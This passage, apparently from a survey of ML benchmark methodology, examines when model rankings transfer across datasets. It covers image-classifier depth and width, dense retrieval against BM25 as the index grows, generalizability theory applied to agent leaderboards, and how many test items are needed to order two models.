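| 2 | 0.425 | -0.179 |

With 1,000 classes, wide networks did better and depth helped a little. With five or two classes, deep networks did clearly worse and width mattered less. Some networks that rank high on a benchmark with many classes would therefore rank low on a task with few. The fixed computing budget probably made the rankings differ more, because a network that uses more of it for depth generally has less left for width.

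The same pattern appears in the other datasets. The best networks for ImageNet had at least ten blocks in total, while the best for Powerline and Natural had fewer than ten. CIFAR-100 strongly favoured wide networks, as ImageNet did, but it also favoured shallow ones, whereas depth did not matter on the 100-class ImageNet. Something besides the number of classes must explain this difference, possibly the size of the images, which are 32 pixels across in CIFAR-100 and 256 in ImageNet.

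It is less clear why deeper networks do worse when there are few classes. Memorizing the small datasets does not explain it, because on Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100 the deeper networks also made more errors on their own training images. That points to a difficulty in training. Longer training did little to help, since the order barely changed when Tuggener and colleagues trained the five best and five worst networks on Natural and Powerline for five times as long. However, they did not tune the training settings for each network, and a different learning rate (the size of each correction during training) might have helped the deep ones.

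All this concerns learning methods. For a trained model, the number of classes matters in a simpler way, through class coverage, which is how many of the categories met in use appear in the benchmark. Suppose model A leads model B by g points on the classes in the benchmark and trails by h points on the missing ones. If a share c of the inputs in use comes from the benchmark's classes, A remains ahead only if

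c × g > (1 - c) × h, or equivalently c > h / (g + h)

If A leads by 3 points on the benchmark's classes but trails by 10 on the others, it is the better choice only when the benchmark's classes make up more than 77% of the data it will be used on. If A also leads on the missing classes, poor coverage does not change the ranking.

### Connections and sizes

*NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) separates a network's size, which includes depth and width, from its topology, the pattern of connections inside it. The benchmark is for architecture search, in which software looks for good network designs automatically, and it records the results of training every candidate in two large sets.

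In the topology set, each network repeats a small cell with six connections. Each connection uses one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, about 6,500 of them truly distinct. In the size set, all networks use the same cell, but each of five layers has one of eight widths, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 networks. Dong and colleagues trained both sets on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on pictures from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16 pixels across.

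The topologies ranked in roughly the same order on all three datasets, but the order of the sizes differed considerably between datasets. This fits what Tuggener and colleagues found about depth and width. It suggests, as a rough rule, that a good topology works well on many datasets, while the best dimensions for a network depend on the data.

The contrast may be partly due to how the two sets were composed. One of the five operations removes a connection, so the topology set includes cells with most or all of their connections missing. These networks do badly on any dataset, which raises the overall agreement between rankings. Every network in the size set has the same working cell, so it has no such networks. Dong and colleagues found that the rank correlation between datasets fell sharply when they looked only at the best candidates, and warned that the best network on one dataset might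 not perform well when transferred directly to another.

A later paper on the topology set, *FEAR* (Dey, Shah and Bubeck, 2021), gives a more extreme example of rankings changing with the data. It examined synflow, a score that rates an untrained network without using any data. Earlier research had found that synflow agreed fairly well with the true order of these networks on all three image datasets. Dey and colleagues made an artificial dataset in the format of CIFAR-10, with random noise for pictures and labels assigned by ten random networks. On this dataset, synflow's correlation with the true order of 1,000 architectures was almost exactly zero. A network gets the same synflow score whatever the dataset, so the true order must have changed. Classifying random noise has no practical use, though, and Dey and colleagues describe the result only as an existence proof.

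### Activity recognition

Data from wearable sensors vary in more ways than photographs do. *WHAR Arena* (Burzer, King and colleagues, 2026) presents HARENA, a benchmark for recognizing activities such as walking from the sensors in phones, watches and similar devices. Its 29 datasets each have between 4 and 94 participants, 2 to 33 activities and 3 to 133 sensor channels, which are streams of measurements such as acceleration in one direction. Burzer and colleagues trained 16 neural architectures and three older methods from scratch on each dataset, using the same training procedure, and tested them on people who were not in the training data.

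Eight methods came first on at least one dataset. Among the 17 methods that came close to the best on some dataset, the median Kendall's tau between two single datasets was 0.21, so about 40% of the pairs of methods changed order. In one comparison out of twenty, tau was below -0.16. Part of this disagreement must be noise, because Burzer and colleagues used only one random seed per configuration and some datasets have very few participants. Rankings agreed more when averaged over more datasets, with a median tau of 0.68 between two separate groups of 14 datasets.

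The eight leading architectures also averaged within 2.2 points of one another in macro-F1, a score that weights all activities equally. CNN-HAR, a convolutional network from 2015, had the best average rank but won on only five datasets. Across all the datasets, it trailed the winner by only 3.1 points on average and never by more than 10.3. The random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, won on six datasets but trailed the winner by 7.6 points on average.

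Burzer and colleagues found that the methods' rankings were similar on datasets with few activity classes and datasets with many. When they divided the datasets at 12 activities, all but one of the methods moved by less than two places in average rank between the two groups. Rankings on two datasets from the same group agreed about as well as rankings on two from different groups.

The number of sensor channels mattered more. The random forest had an average rank of 13.1 on datasets with fewer than nine channels and 6.1 on the rest. Several recurrent networks, which read the signal step by step, instead ranked worse when there were many channels. Rankings from two datasets on the same side of the nine-channel line had an average Spearman correlation of 0.55 or 0.58, depending on the side, compared with 0.41 for datasets on opposite sides. Datasets with many channels tend to have fewer participants,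 but the shifts in rank remained when Burzer and colleagues allowed for that.

HARENA doesn't refute the ImageNet experiment. Its datasets have at most 33 classes, so it can't show what happens between 33 and 1,000. Comparing groups of existing datasets is also a less precise test than deleting classes from one dataset without changing the remaining images. HARENA does show that the number of classes doesn't always predict which rankings will agree. The number of classes changed which networks did best on photographs, but on wearable data the number of input signals did.

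### Search in a growing collection

A search system has to pick the right passage from an index, the collection it searches, so each added passage is one more wrong answer to avoid, much like an additional class. Search engines have traditionally used keyword methods such as BM25, which scores a passage by the query words it contains. In dense retrieval, a neural network turns the query and each passage into a vector, or list of numbers, and the system returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. This method can find a relevant passage that shares no words with the query.

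Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, tested both on 6,980 real Bing queries. They began with an index of relevant passages and added random ones until it held 8.8 million. A system's score on a query is 1 divided by the rank of the correct passage, or 0 if that passage isn't in the top ten. The table shows average scores multiplied by 100. The number of dimensions is the length of the vectors. Some of the models were trained with "hard negatives", which are passages that look relevant but aren't.

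| System | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.93 | 63.88 | 40.14 | 17.56 |
| Dense, 128 dimensions, no hard negatives | 87.50 | 68.63 | 39.76 | 15.71 |
| Dense, 768 dimensions, no hard negatives | 88.99 | 71.06 | 42.24 | 17.34 |
| Dense, 768 dimensions, hard negatives | 91.48 | 79.42 | 56.05 | 28.55 |

The two dense systems trained without hard negatives were well ahead of BM25 in the smallest index and behind it in the largest, although the larger system was practically tied with it there. The system trained with hard negatives stayed far ahead of BM25 at every index size, but its advantage shrank. By a related measure of error, it made 42.5% as many errors as BM25 in the smallest index and 86.7% as many in the largest.

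Reimers and Gurevych explain the decline with a simple formula. If each irrelevant passage has a probability p of landing closer to the query than the correct one, and these events are independent, then in an index of n passages

probability of at least one false positive = 1 - (1 - p)^(n - 1)

If each wrong passage has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the correct one, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with 10,000 passages and 63% with a million. Reimers and Gurevych proved that, for vectors spread evenly in all directions, a wrong passage is more likely to outscore the correct one when the vectors have fewer dimensions. Real vectors crowd into a small part of the space, which makes these errors more likely still. When Reimers and Gurevych filled the index with 100 million strings of random letters, the 768-dimensional systems ranked one of the strings above the correct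 passage for 7% to 8.5% of queries. BM25 never did, because a random string almost never contains a query word.

The ranking can reverse because the two kinds of system fail for different reasons. BM25 fails when the query and the passage use different words, which happens even in a small index. A dense system can match them despite the different wording, but it is more prone to false positives, which increase as the index grows. The index size at which the order reverses, if it does, depends on how well training has suppressed these false positives.

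Later studies are divided:

- *Aethel* (2026) reports a reversal in a collection of financial documents. Dense retrieval led BM25 by 0.84 to 0.80 with 100 chunks of text and trailed by 0.45 to 0.70 with about 4,100. There were only 20 queries, so the early lead amounts to less than one query, but the later deficit amounts to five.
- *As We May Search* (2026) found dense retrieval ahead of BM25 at every size it tested, up to a million documents.
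- *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) enlarged a collection of about 100,000 documents tenfold. BM25 improved slightly and the dense systems got worse, but their order didn't change.

Other pairs of methods show similar effects. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding documents for a language model that answers questions about a fictional company. They used 28 collections, each containing the one before it, from 1,144 documents to 511,959, and kept the questions and the most misleading documents the same. In the smallest collection, an agent that opened and searched files step by step scored 77.4 against 74.7 for BM25, a lead within the margin of error. BM25 matched the agent at around 10 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and led by 50.5 to 30.7 in the full collection. The agent could make at most 80 calls to the language model per question.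 It reached that limit on 31% of questions in the full collection, but its accuracy also fell on the rest. Dense retrieval trailed BM25 at every size.

Differences in the rate of decline don't always change the ranking. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) found that, as the collection grows, dense retrieval declines more than generative retrieval, in which a model directly produces the document's identifier. In *FormBench* (2026), a test on patents for chemical and other formulations, OpenAI's embedding model lost 53% of its score as the collection grew to about 749,000 distractor passages, while a model fine-tuned on the subject lost 31%. But the fine-tuned model started well ahead, at 0.746 to 0.497, so the ranking stayed the same. A test on a small index is most likely to mislead when the leader is only slightly ahead and more prone to false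 positives.

### Why a narrow pool lowers agreement

Hardt reports that architectures rank similarly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while Tuggener and colleagues found almost no relation between the two rankings. One reason for such contradictions is that the studies compare different pools of candidates. Studies that find that rankings transfer often use a historical series, in which each architecture became famous by clearly improving on earlier ones. Studies that find that rankings depend on the data tend to use candidates that are much more similar to each other.

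A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a candidate's score on a dataset is the sum of its general quality, an adjustment for how well it suits that dataset, and random noise. If these three parts are independent, with variances Q, D and E that are the same on both datasets, the correlation between scores on two datasets is

correlation = Q / (Q + D + E)

If the adjustment has a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of half a point, then D = 1 and E = 0.25. In a historical series where general quality has a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation is 64/65.25, or 0.98. In a pool where general quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is 1/2.25, or 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, Kendall's tau is about 0.88 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. The data has the same size of effect in both cases, but someone studying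 the historical series would conclude that rankings transfer, while someone studying the other pool would conclude that they don't.

Dey and colleagues show the same effect without changing the dataset. They devised a method for estimating the final ranking of architectures using little compute, which trains each one briefly, freezes most of it, and trains the rest a little longer. The table gives the Spearman correlation between this estimate and the ranking after full training, first for all 1,000 architectures and then for only the best of them.

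| Dataset | All 1,000 | Best half | Best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Small ImageNet, 120 classes | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

On CIFAR-10, the estimate looks excellent for the full set but poor for the best tenth. To avoid this problem, Burzer and colleagues left two weak methods out of their agreement figures, because methods that are bad on every dataset make rankings look more stable than they are.

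However, a narrow pool can't explain the negative correlations. In the simple model, the correlation approaches zero as the candidates become more alike but never falls below it. The values of -0.38 for Natural and -0.436 for Powerline require that whatever helped on ImageNet hurt performance on those datasets, as depth did. The pool of 500 also wasn't especially narrow in accuracy, since error rates on CIFAR-10 differed by more than 20 points.

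Those 500 networks shared a computing budget and a type of block. In a historical series, by contrast, new kinds of block or more computation may improve results on almost any dataset. Dong and colleagues noticed, for example, that larger networks tended to be more accurate when computation was not limited. Without such general advantages, the 500 networks differed largely in how they divided their budget between depth and width, and the best division depended on the dataset. The ImageNot result is compatible with this account, because ImageNot has as many classes as ImageNet, so a similar division should work best on both.

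### Separating the pool from the data

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the data, researchers would have to train architectures from a historical series and from a random pool with equal computing budgets on the same datasets. They could pick groups from each with the same spread of ImageNet accuracy. They would then draw several random selections of, for example, 5, 50 and 500 classes from one large source, with the same number of training images and test images in each. Tuning every architecture the same amount on every selection would show whether deep networks are really poorly suited to few classes or had just been given the wrong settings.

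Each architecture would also need several training runs per selection, because rankings can't be expected to agree better across datasets than across repeated runs on the same data. Dong and colleagues measured something close to this limit for the best fifth of their topologies, where the ranking from a single run agreed with the ranking from the average of several runs at a tau of only 0.70 to 0.77. Among similar architectures, a tau of 0.7 between two datasets would not be evidence that the data had changed the ranking.

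An informative test would compare how well rankings agree between selections with the same number of classes and between selections with different numbers. If the narrowness of the pool explains the low correlations, agreement should be about the same in both cases, and the historical and random groups should look alike once their spread is equal. If the number of classes has its own effect, rankings from 5 and 500 classes should agree less than rankings from two different sets of 500, whichever pool the architectures came from. The researchers should also report how many points a user would lose by using the winner from one selection on another, because tau alone doesn't show this.

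## The view that a ranking is reliable only for a stated claim

Researchers who hold the third view think the question "does the ranking transfer?" cannot be answered until someone specifies what is being ranked, such as language models or finished products built on them, and under which conditions the ranking should hold.

This view comes from educational testing, where examiners need to know how much a result depends on the particular questions and markers. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory, a statistical method for measuring each of these influences separately.

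### Splitting a score into its sources

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching text first published in 1992, explains the method with an invented writing test. Everyone answers the same essay prompts, and the same raters mark every essay. Brennan calls prompts and raters facets, meaning sets of similar conditions that the examiner would accept as interchangeable. The universe of generalization is the range of prompts and raters over which the examiner wants the result to hold. A person's universe score is their average over that range.

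A hard prompt lowers everyone's score but leaves the ranking alone. An interaction can change the ranking: a prompt about sailing helps people who sail, and a different prompt would help someone else. In Brennan's example, lasting differences between people have a variance of 0.25, person-by-prompt interactions 0.15, person-by-rater interactions 0.04, and everything left over 0.12. Averaging over three prompts and two raters shrinks the last three:

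reliability = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6) = 0.74

Another examiner may intend to use the same three prompts every time. For that examiner, skill at those prompts is part of what the test should measure, so the prompt term (0.15/3 = 0.05) counts as a real difference between people and moves into the numerator. Reliability rises to 0.30/0.34, or 0.88, with the same essays and marks. However, this examiner can't say how people would rank on any other prompts.

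### The formula for AI models

In AI evaluation, models take the place of people, and the facets are benchmarks, items and scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a language model tools and turns its output into actions. If every model runs on n_b benchmarks with n_i items each, in n_a scaffolds, then

reliability = M / [M + MB/n_b + MS/n_a + MBS/(n_b n_a) + MI/(n_b n_i) + E/(n_b n_i n_a)]

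The letters stand for variances:

- M: lasting differences between models, averaged over all the conditions in the claim
- MB: model-by-benchmark effects, where a model does unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark
- MS: model-by-scaffold effects, where a scaffold suits one model better than another
- MBS: advantages that a model has only in a certain scaffold on a certain benchmark
- MI: model-by-item effects, such as one model happening to know the answer to one question
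- E: noise, including the luck of a single run

Reliability ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' observed scores and their universe scores. The earlier formula for the correlation between two datasets, Q / (Q + D + E), is the simplest case, with one benchmark and no scaffolds. The same formula also covers the other two views, since rankings transfer when M is large compared with the other terms and depend on the dataset when MB is large.

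The formula leaves out differences in difficulty because they affect all models alike. A reliability figure for the scores themselves has to include these differences in the denominator, which lowers it from 0.74 to 0.68 in Brennan's example. Scaffolds can differ in difficulty too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold cut the number of tasks GPT-4o solved from ten to six, but the same scaffold was the worst for all three models. With so few tasks, none of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffold was statistically significant.

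### More items or more benchmarks

Suppose M = 1, MB = 1, and the two item-level terms, MI and E, add up to 4. All models run in the same scaffold that will be used in practice, so the scaffold terms drop out. The table shows the results for different designs. The last column gives the chance that two randomly chosen models are ranked correctly, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Benchmarks | Items on each | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
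|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.65 | 80% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.81 | 85% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.88 | 89% |

With one benchmark of 100 items, reliability is 1 / (1 + 1 + 4/100) = 0.49. Adding more items can't raise it above 0.5, because that shrinks only the item term, which is already small. Ten benchmarks of ten items each use the same total number of items and give 1 / (1 + 1/10 + 4/100) = 0.88. The item term stays the same because it depends on the total number of items, but the model-by-benchmark term is ten times smaller.

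At an equal budget, using more benchmarks therefore improves reliability more than using more items per benchmark whenever models' standing varies between benchmarks. The advantage disappears if MB is zero, and it shrinks if the extra benchmarks are of poor quality or expensive to set up. It also matters only for a broad claim. A company that needs a model for exactly the kind of work in the first benchmark can treat MB as a real difference between models. For that company, the ranking's reliability with 100 items is 2/2.04, or 0.98, so adding nine more benchmarks would waste money.

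### Reliability on agent benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Nine came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public platform run from Princeton University, with almost 30,000 attempts at 1,117 tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. (A language model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.) The other 13 came from the Harbor Index collection and served only to check the results on pooling benchmarks.

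They asked how reliably each of the nine benchmarks ranks systems, where a system is a particular model in a particular scaffold. They also asked how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, where a model's advantage should persist when the scaffold changes.

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Systems | Models | Models, endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
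| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
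| AssistantBench | Looking things up online | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks ranked systems reliably, with reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994, but their reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. A customer buying a complete agent could trust all nine rankings for that kind of task, but a developer choosing a model to put into a different scaffold could trust only a few of them. Even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability for models by less than 0.10 on every benchmark. The number of tasks was also a poor guide to how reliably a benchmark ranked models. The two benchmarks with the most tasks had reliabilities of 0.148 and 0.375, while CORE-Bench Hard had 0.841 with 45 tasks.

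These figures concern new tasks of the same kind. Hardy and colleagues projected a reliability of about 0.44 when a single benchmark is used to support the broader claim that one model is better than another across many kinds of agent work. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability to 0.75. They also estimated that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, whereas running the full set costs more than $47,000.

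Their variance estimates explain why reliability is still well below 1 with nine benchmarks. Squaring the central estimates gives variances of about 0.61 for M, 0.27 for MB, 0.13 for MS, 0.30 for MBS, 0.77 for MI and 3.29 for E. With all 1,117 tasks and one scaffold, the formula gives a reliability of 0.76, and most of the remaining error is MS, which more benchmarks can't reduce. A second scaffold would raise reliability to 0.84, even if the evaluators halved the number of tasks to offset the extra runs.

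Hardy and colleagues then compared their estimates of the models' lasting differences with rankings on four outside benchmarks. Kendall's tau averaged 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for a plain average of the models' scores. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and they could not rule out in any of the four that the two methods were equally good.

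### How much the scaffold matters

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about models. He analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done in a computer terminal. He split the variance in ability into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the specific pairing of the two.

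On SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in the first estimate, the scaffold for 38% and the pair for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so nobody could separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, and the split for those runs came mostly from the statistical method's assumptions. Bulut therefore kept only models that had run in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that had run at least two models. In this smaller set, the model accounted for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the pair for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the corresponding figures were 91%, 5% and 4%.

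The pairing of model and scaffold affects the order of models within one scaffold, and its share was small on both benchmarks. In 15 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified between two models that had both run in the same two scaffolds, the order reversed twice, each time with a small gap. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut also estimated each model's ability without using any runs in the benchmark's standard scaffold. For 25 models, these estimates correlated at 0.95 with ability in that scaffold.

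Much of the disagreement with Hardy and colleagues comes from how much the models vary, not from the scaffolds. Both analyses measure ability in log odds, so their variances are roughly comparable. The pair variance was 0.31 in Bulut's smaller SWE-bench set and 0.10 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a whole. The matching terms in the pooled Holistic Agent Leaderboard data, MS and MBS, add up to 0.43. The model variance differs much more, at 5.11 and 2.40 in Bulut's two datasets and 0.88 for M and MB together in the pooled data. The SWE-bench runs span three years, and the share of problems solved ranges from 0.4% to 79%. As with architectures, rankings are more stable in such a varied pool than among similar models.

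### From a score to a claim

Reliability describes whether a ranking would repeat under new conditions, but a repeatable ranking may still order models by something other than the ability in the claim. Validity theory, which also comes from psychological and educational testing, deals with this problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to benchmarks by treating every conclusion as a measurement plus a set of assumptions. They distinguish five inferences:

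| Inference | Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would keep its rank on endless items of the same kind | The items are independent of the models, come independently from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would keep its rank on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and one scoring rule is informative about others |
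| Conceptualization | It would keep its rank at the task in general, such as recognizing images | The benchmark captures the task, its data represent the classes, and its scoring rule rewards good work |
| Predictability | No model could do much better than the best one tested | The models are diverse, the data are plentiful and include the relevant information |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful side effects |

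Broader claims need more of these steps, and one failed step can invalidate the whole argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers state the claim, list its conditions, look for evidence for and against it, and then narrow the claim to fit. Using this procedure for ImageNet, they moved from a claim about error rates to one about rankings.

In their other case, the ranking was unreliable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams predicted outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds, using survey data on 4,242 families. The best model for grades scored 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When researchers redrew the test data at random, the top model for grades changed more than half the time, so the challenge couldn't establish which method was best. The results still supported the claim that every method predicted poorly,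 which doesn't depend on the ranking. They didn't support the stronger claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because the survey missed important facts despite having almost 13,000 variables. For example, one child got better grades than predicted thanks to support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded.

Claims about a general ability, such as programming, need further checks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several, including content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) emphasizes correlations between benchmark scores. Scores on benchmarks for the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

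The Holistic Agent Leaderboard does badly on this test. Three of its benchmarks, SciCode, SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO, consist of programming problems, yet Hardy and colleagues' figures show almost no agreement between the three rankings, with a tau of 0.03 to 0.23 for each pair. The two benchmarks on the leaderboard that agreed most, with a tau of 0.59, cover data analysis and airline customer service. The small number of models and the differences between scaffolds could explain some of this, but the scores don't justify calling the top model on any one of the programming benchmarks the best programmer.

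### Whether benchmarks are a sample of anything

The reliability formula assumes that the benchmarks are a random sample from the universe in the claim. Real benchmarks are not, because their builders choose tasks that they can collect and score, and a whole collection of benchmarks may share a bias. For example, all nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard data score each task as pass or fail, so a model that is good at work with a clear right answer may have an advantage on all of them.

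Averaging can't remove an advantage that all the benchmarks share. In the example with ten benchmarks of ten items, suppose that 0.3 of the model-by-benchmark variance comes from such a shared bias and only 0.7 differs from one benchmark to the next. The reliability for real use is then

1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.7/10 + 4/100) = 0.71

An analyst who sees only these ten benchmarks can't tell the shared bias from lasting differences between models, so they will count it as M and report a reliability of 1.3/1.41, or 0.92. The bias lowers the true reliability from 0.88 to 0.71 while raising the reported one.

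Analyzing the benchmark scores cannot reveal this error, because finding it takes evidence from outside the collection, preferably from actual use. Brennan acknowledges that the investigator chooses the universe and that others may have no interest in it. Hardy and colleagues likewise limit their results to tasks that resemble current benchmarks. The assumption is explicit in the theory, which is better than leaving it unstated, but nobody can draw a random sample of "agent work" without a list of what that includes.

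### Estimates from few scaffolds

The variances are also uncertain. Brennan recommends measuring every person under every condition, with many conditions for each facet, and agent leaderboards do neither. Each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on a single benchmark. Only two of the 24 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini had run in both of its scaffolds, and only one model had on USACO. The low reliability for models on these two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that scaffolds reorder models. On Online-Mind2Web, ten of the 13 models had run in both scaffolds, but two scaffolds are still a tiny sample.

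The pooled figure of 0.75 is uncertain for the same reason. The 95% interval for the standard deviation behind MS runs from 0.05 to 0.61. With the other estimates unchanged, the low end gives a reliability of 0.90 and the high end gives 0.58. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested model safety with four scaffolds and four benchmarks, estimated a reliability of 0.25 with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so its ranking could be worthless or very good.

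Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981) already listed unstable estimates among the theory's problems, along with negative estimates of variance, which are impossible. Newer methods avoid negative values but can give different results. Hardy and colleagues' main method attributed between 1% and 11% of the variation on each benchmark to model-by-task effects, while an alternative based on distances between scores attributed 40% to 57%. Faulty records can distort the estimates just as much. Bulut found two SWE-bench runs whose files wrongly marked all or most tasks as failed, and including them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

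More leaderboard data won't solve the problem if most models still appear in only one scaffold each. Bulut recommends running every new model in a common reference scaffold, and a few strong models in every new scaffold, ideally more than once. Repeated runs would distinguish a scaffold that suits a model from a lucky result.

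## How many test items it takes to order two models

Chance is the first explanation to rule out when two models swap places on a new dataset. How often chance reverses their order depends on the true difference in their performance, how often they disagree and how many items each test has.

### The error in a paired comparison

Suppose models A and B answer the same n items. Give an item the value 1 if only A is right, -1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these values is A's observed lead. Let g be A's true lead, which is the average over an endless supply of such items, and let d be the share of items on which exactly one model is right. The squared value is 1 on a share d of the items and 0 on the rest, so it averages d. The variance of one value is the average square minus the square of the average, or d - g². Averaging over n independent items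 divides the variance by n, so

standard error of the lead = √((d - g²) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed lead and the true one. If observed leads follow a bell curve, the better model comes out ahead with probability Φ(g / standard error), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If d = 0.20 and g = 0.02, model A has a true lead of two points. On 100 items the models disagree about 20 times, and on average A wins 11 of those and B wins 9. The standard error is 4.5 points, more than twice the lead. The table shows, for this gap and three others, the chance that the better model scores higher. It keeps d at 0.20 and counts ties as half.

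| True gap | 100 items | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 2 points | 67% | 84% | 98% |
| 5 points | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 points | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items, so a one-point gap on 2,000 items is as hard to detect as a two-point gap on 500.

A value of 0.20 for d is realistic because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that on most benchmarks the variance of the per-item difference in scores is close to p(1 - p), where p is the models' accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that means two models disagree on about 21% of items, compared with 42% if their mistakes were unrelated. Error bars that treat the two scores as independent are therefore too wide. Closely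 related models may disagree even less. With d = 0.05, a 500-item test would put two models that are two points apart in the right order 98% of the time.

Suppose researchers build two separate benchmarks from the same source. If each ranks A and B correctly with probability q, the two contradict each other with probability 2q(1 - q). For a true gap of two points, the rankings would be reversed 44% of the time with 100 items in each benchmark, 27% with 500 and 4% with 2,000, even though the kind of data had not changed.

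Sampling error probably explains a change at the top of the rankings on the best-known rebuilt test set, the new ImageNet images of Recht and colleagues. The model that ranked fourth on the original images, 0.4 points behind the leader, drew level with that leader on the new images and ranked first. If image classifiers disagree about as often as language models do, the standard error of the difference between two models on 10,000 images at that accuracy is about 0.45 points, and a model that is truly 0.4 points worse would finish ahead about one time in five.

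Claiming that two models reversed order between benchmarks requires convincing evidence for the lead on each one. Suppose model A leads model B by three points on one 500-item benchmark and trails by three on another, and each lead has a standard error of two points. The difference between the leads is six points, with a standard error of 2.8, which is fairly good evidence that the gap changed. But each lead is only one and a half standard errors from zero, so A might really be level with B on one benchmark and worse on the other.

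Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working out the smallest detectable difference before running a test, so that users can decide whether it is worth running at all. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal models and an 80% chance of detecting a real one), the number of items needed is

n = 7.85 × (d - g²) / g²

For the two-point gap this comes to about 3,900 items. With about 350 items, the better model would score higher 80% of the time, so demonstrating its lead takes about eleven times as many items. Both figures assume that the items are independent. If ten questions concern the same passage, they provide less information than ten unrelated questions, and the true standard error is larger.

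### Models that answer differently each time

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from which questions were drawn. The share d includes both, because some disagreements come from lasting differences between the models and others from luck on a single attempt. Averaging several attempts per question reduces only the prediction noise.

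Averaging over several attempts per question can reduce the variance substantially. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, so data noise made up less than a fifth of the total variance. Suppose that 0.04 of a d of 0.20 is data noise and 0.16 is prediction noise. With ten attempts per question, the variance falls to 0.04 + 0.016 = 0.056, and 500 questions order a two-point gap correctly 97% of the time instead of 84%. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two middling models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

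One attempt at each of 5,000 questions takes as much computing time as ten attempts at each of 500, and it would order the same pair of models correctly 99.9% of the time. Adding new questions is therefore better than repeating old ones when new ones are available. Repeated attempts are useful because benchmark builders often run out of good questions before computing time.

Repeated runs can also mislead, because the spread between runs on the same questions contains no data noise. Terminal-Bench based its confidence intervals on such runs, which Wang considers a mistake unless only those particular tasks matter. With 89 tasks and a d of 0.20, one run per model gives a standard error of 4.7 points.

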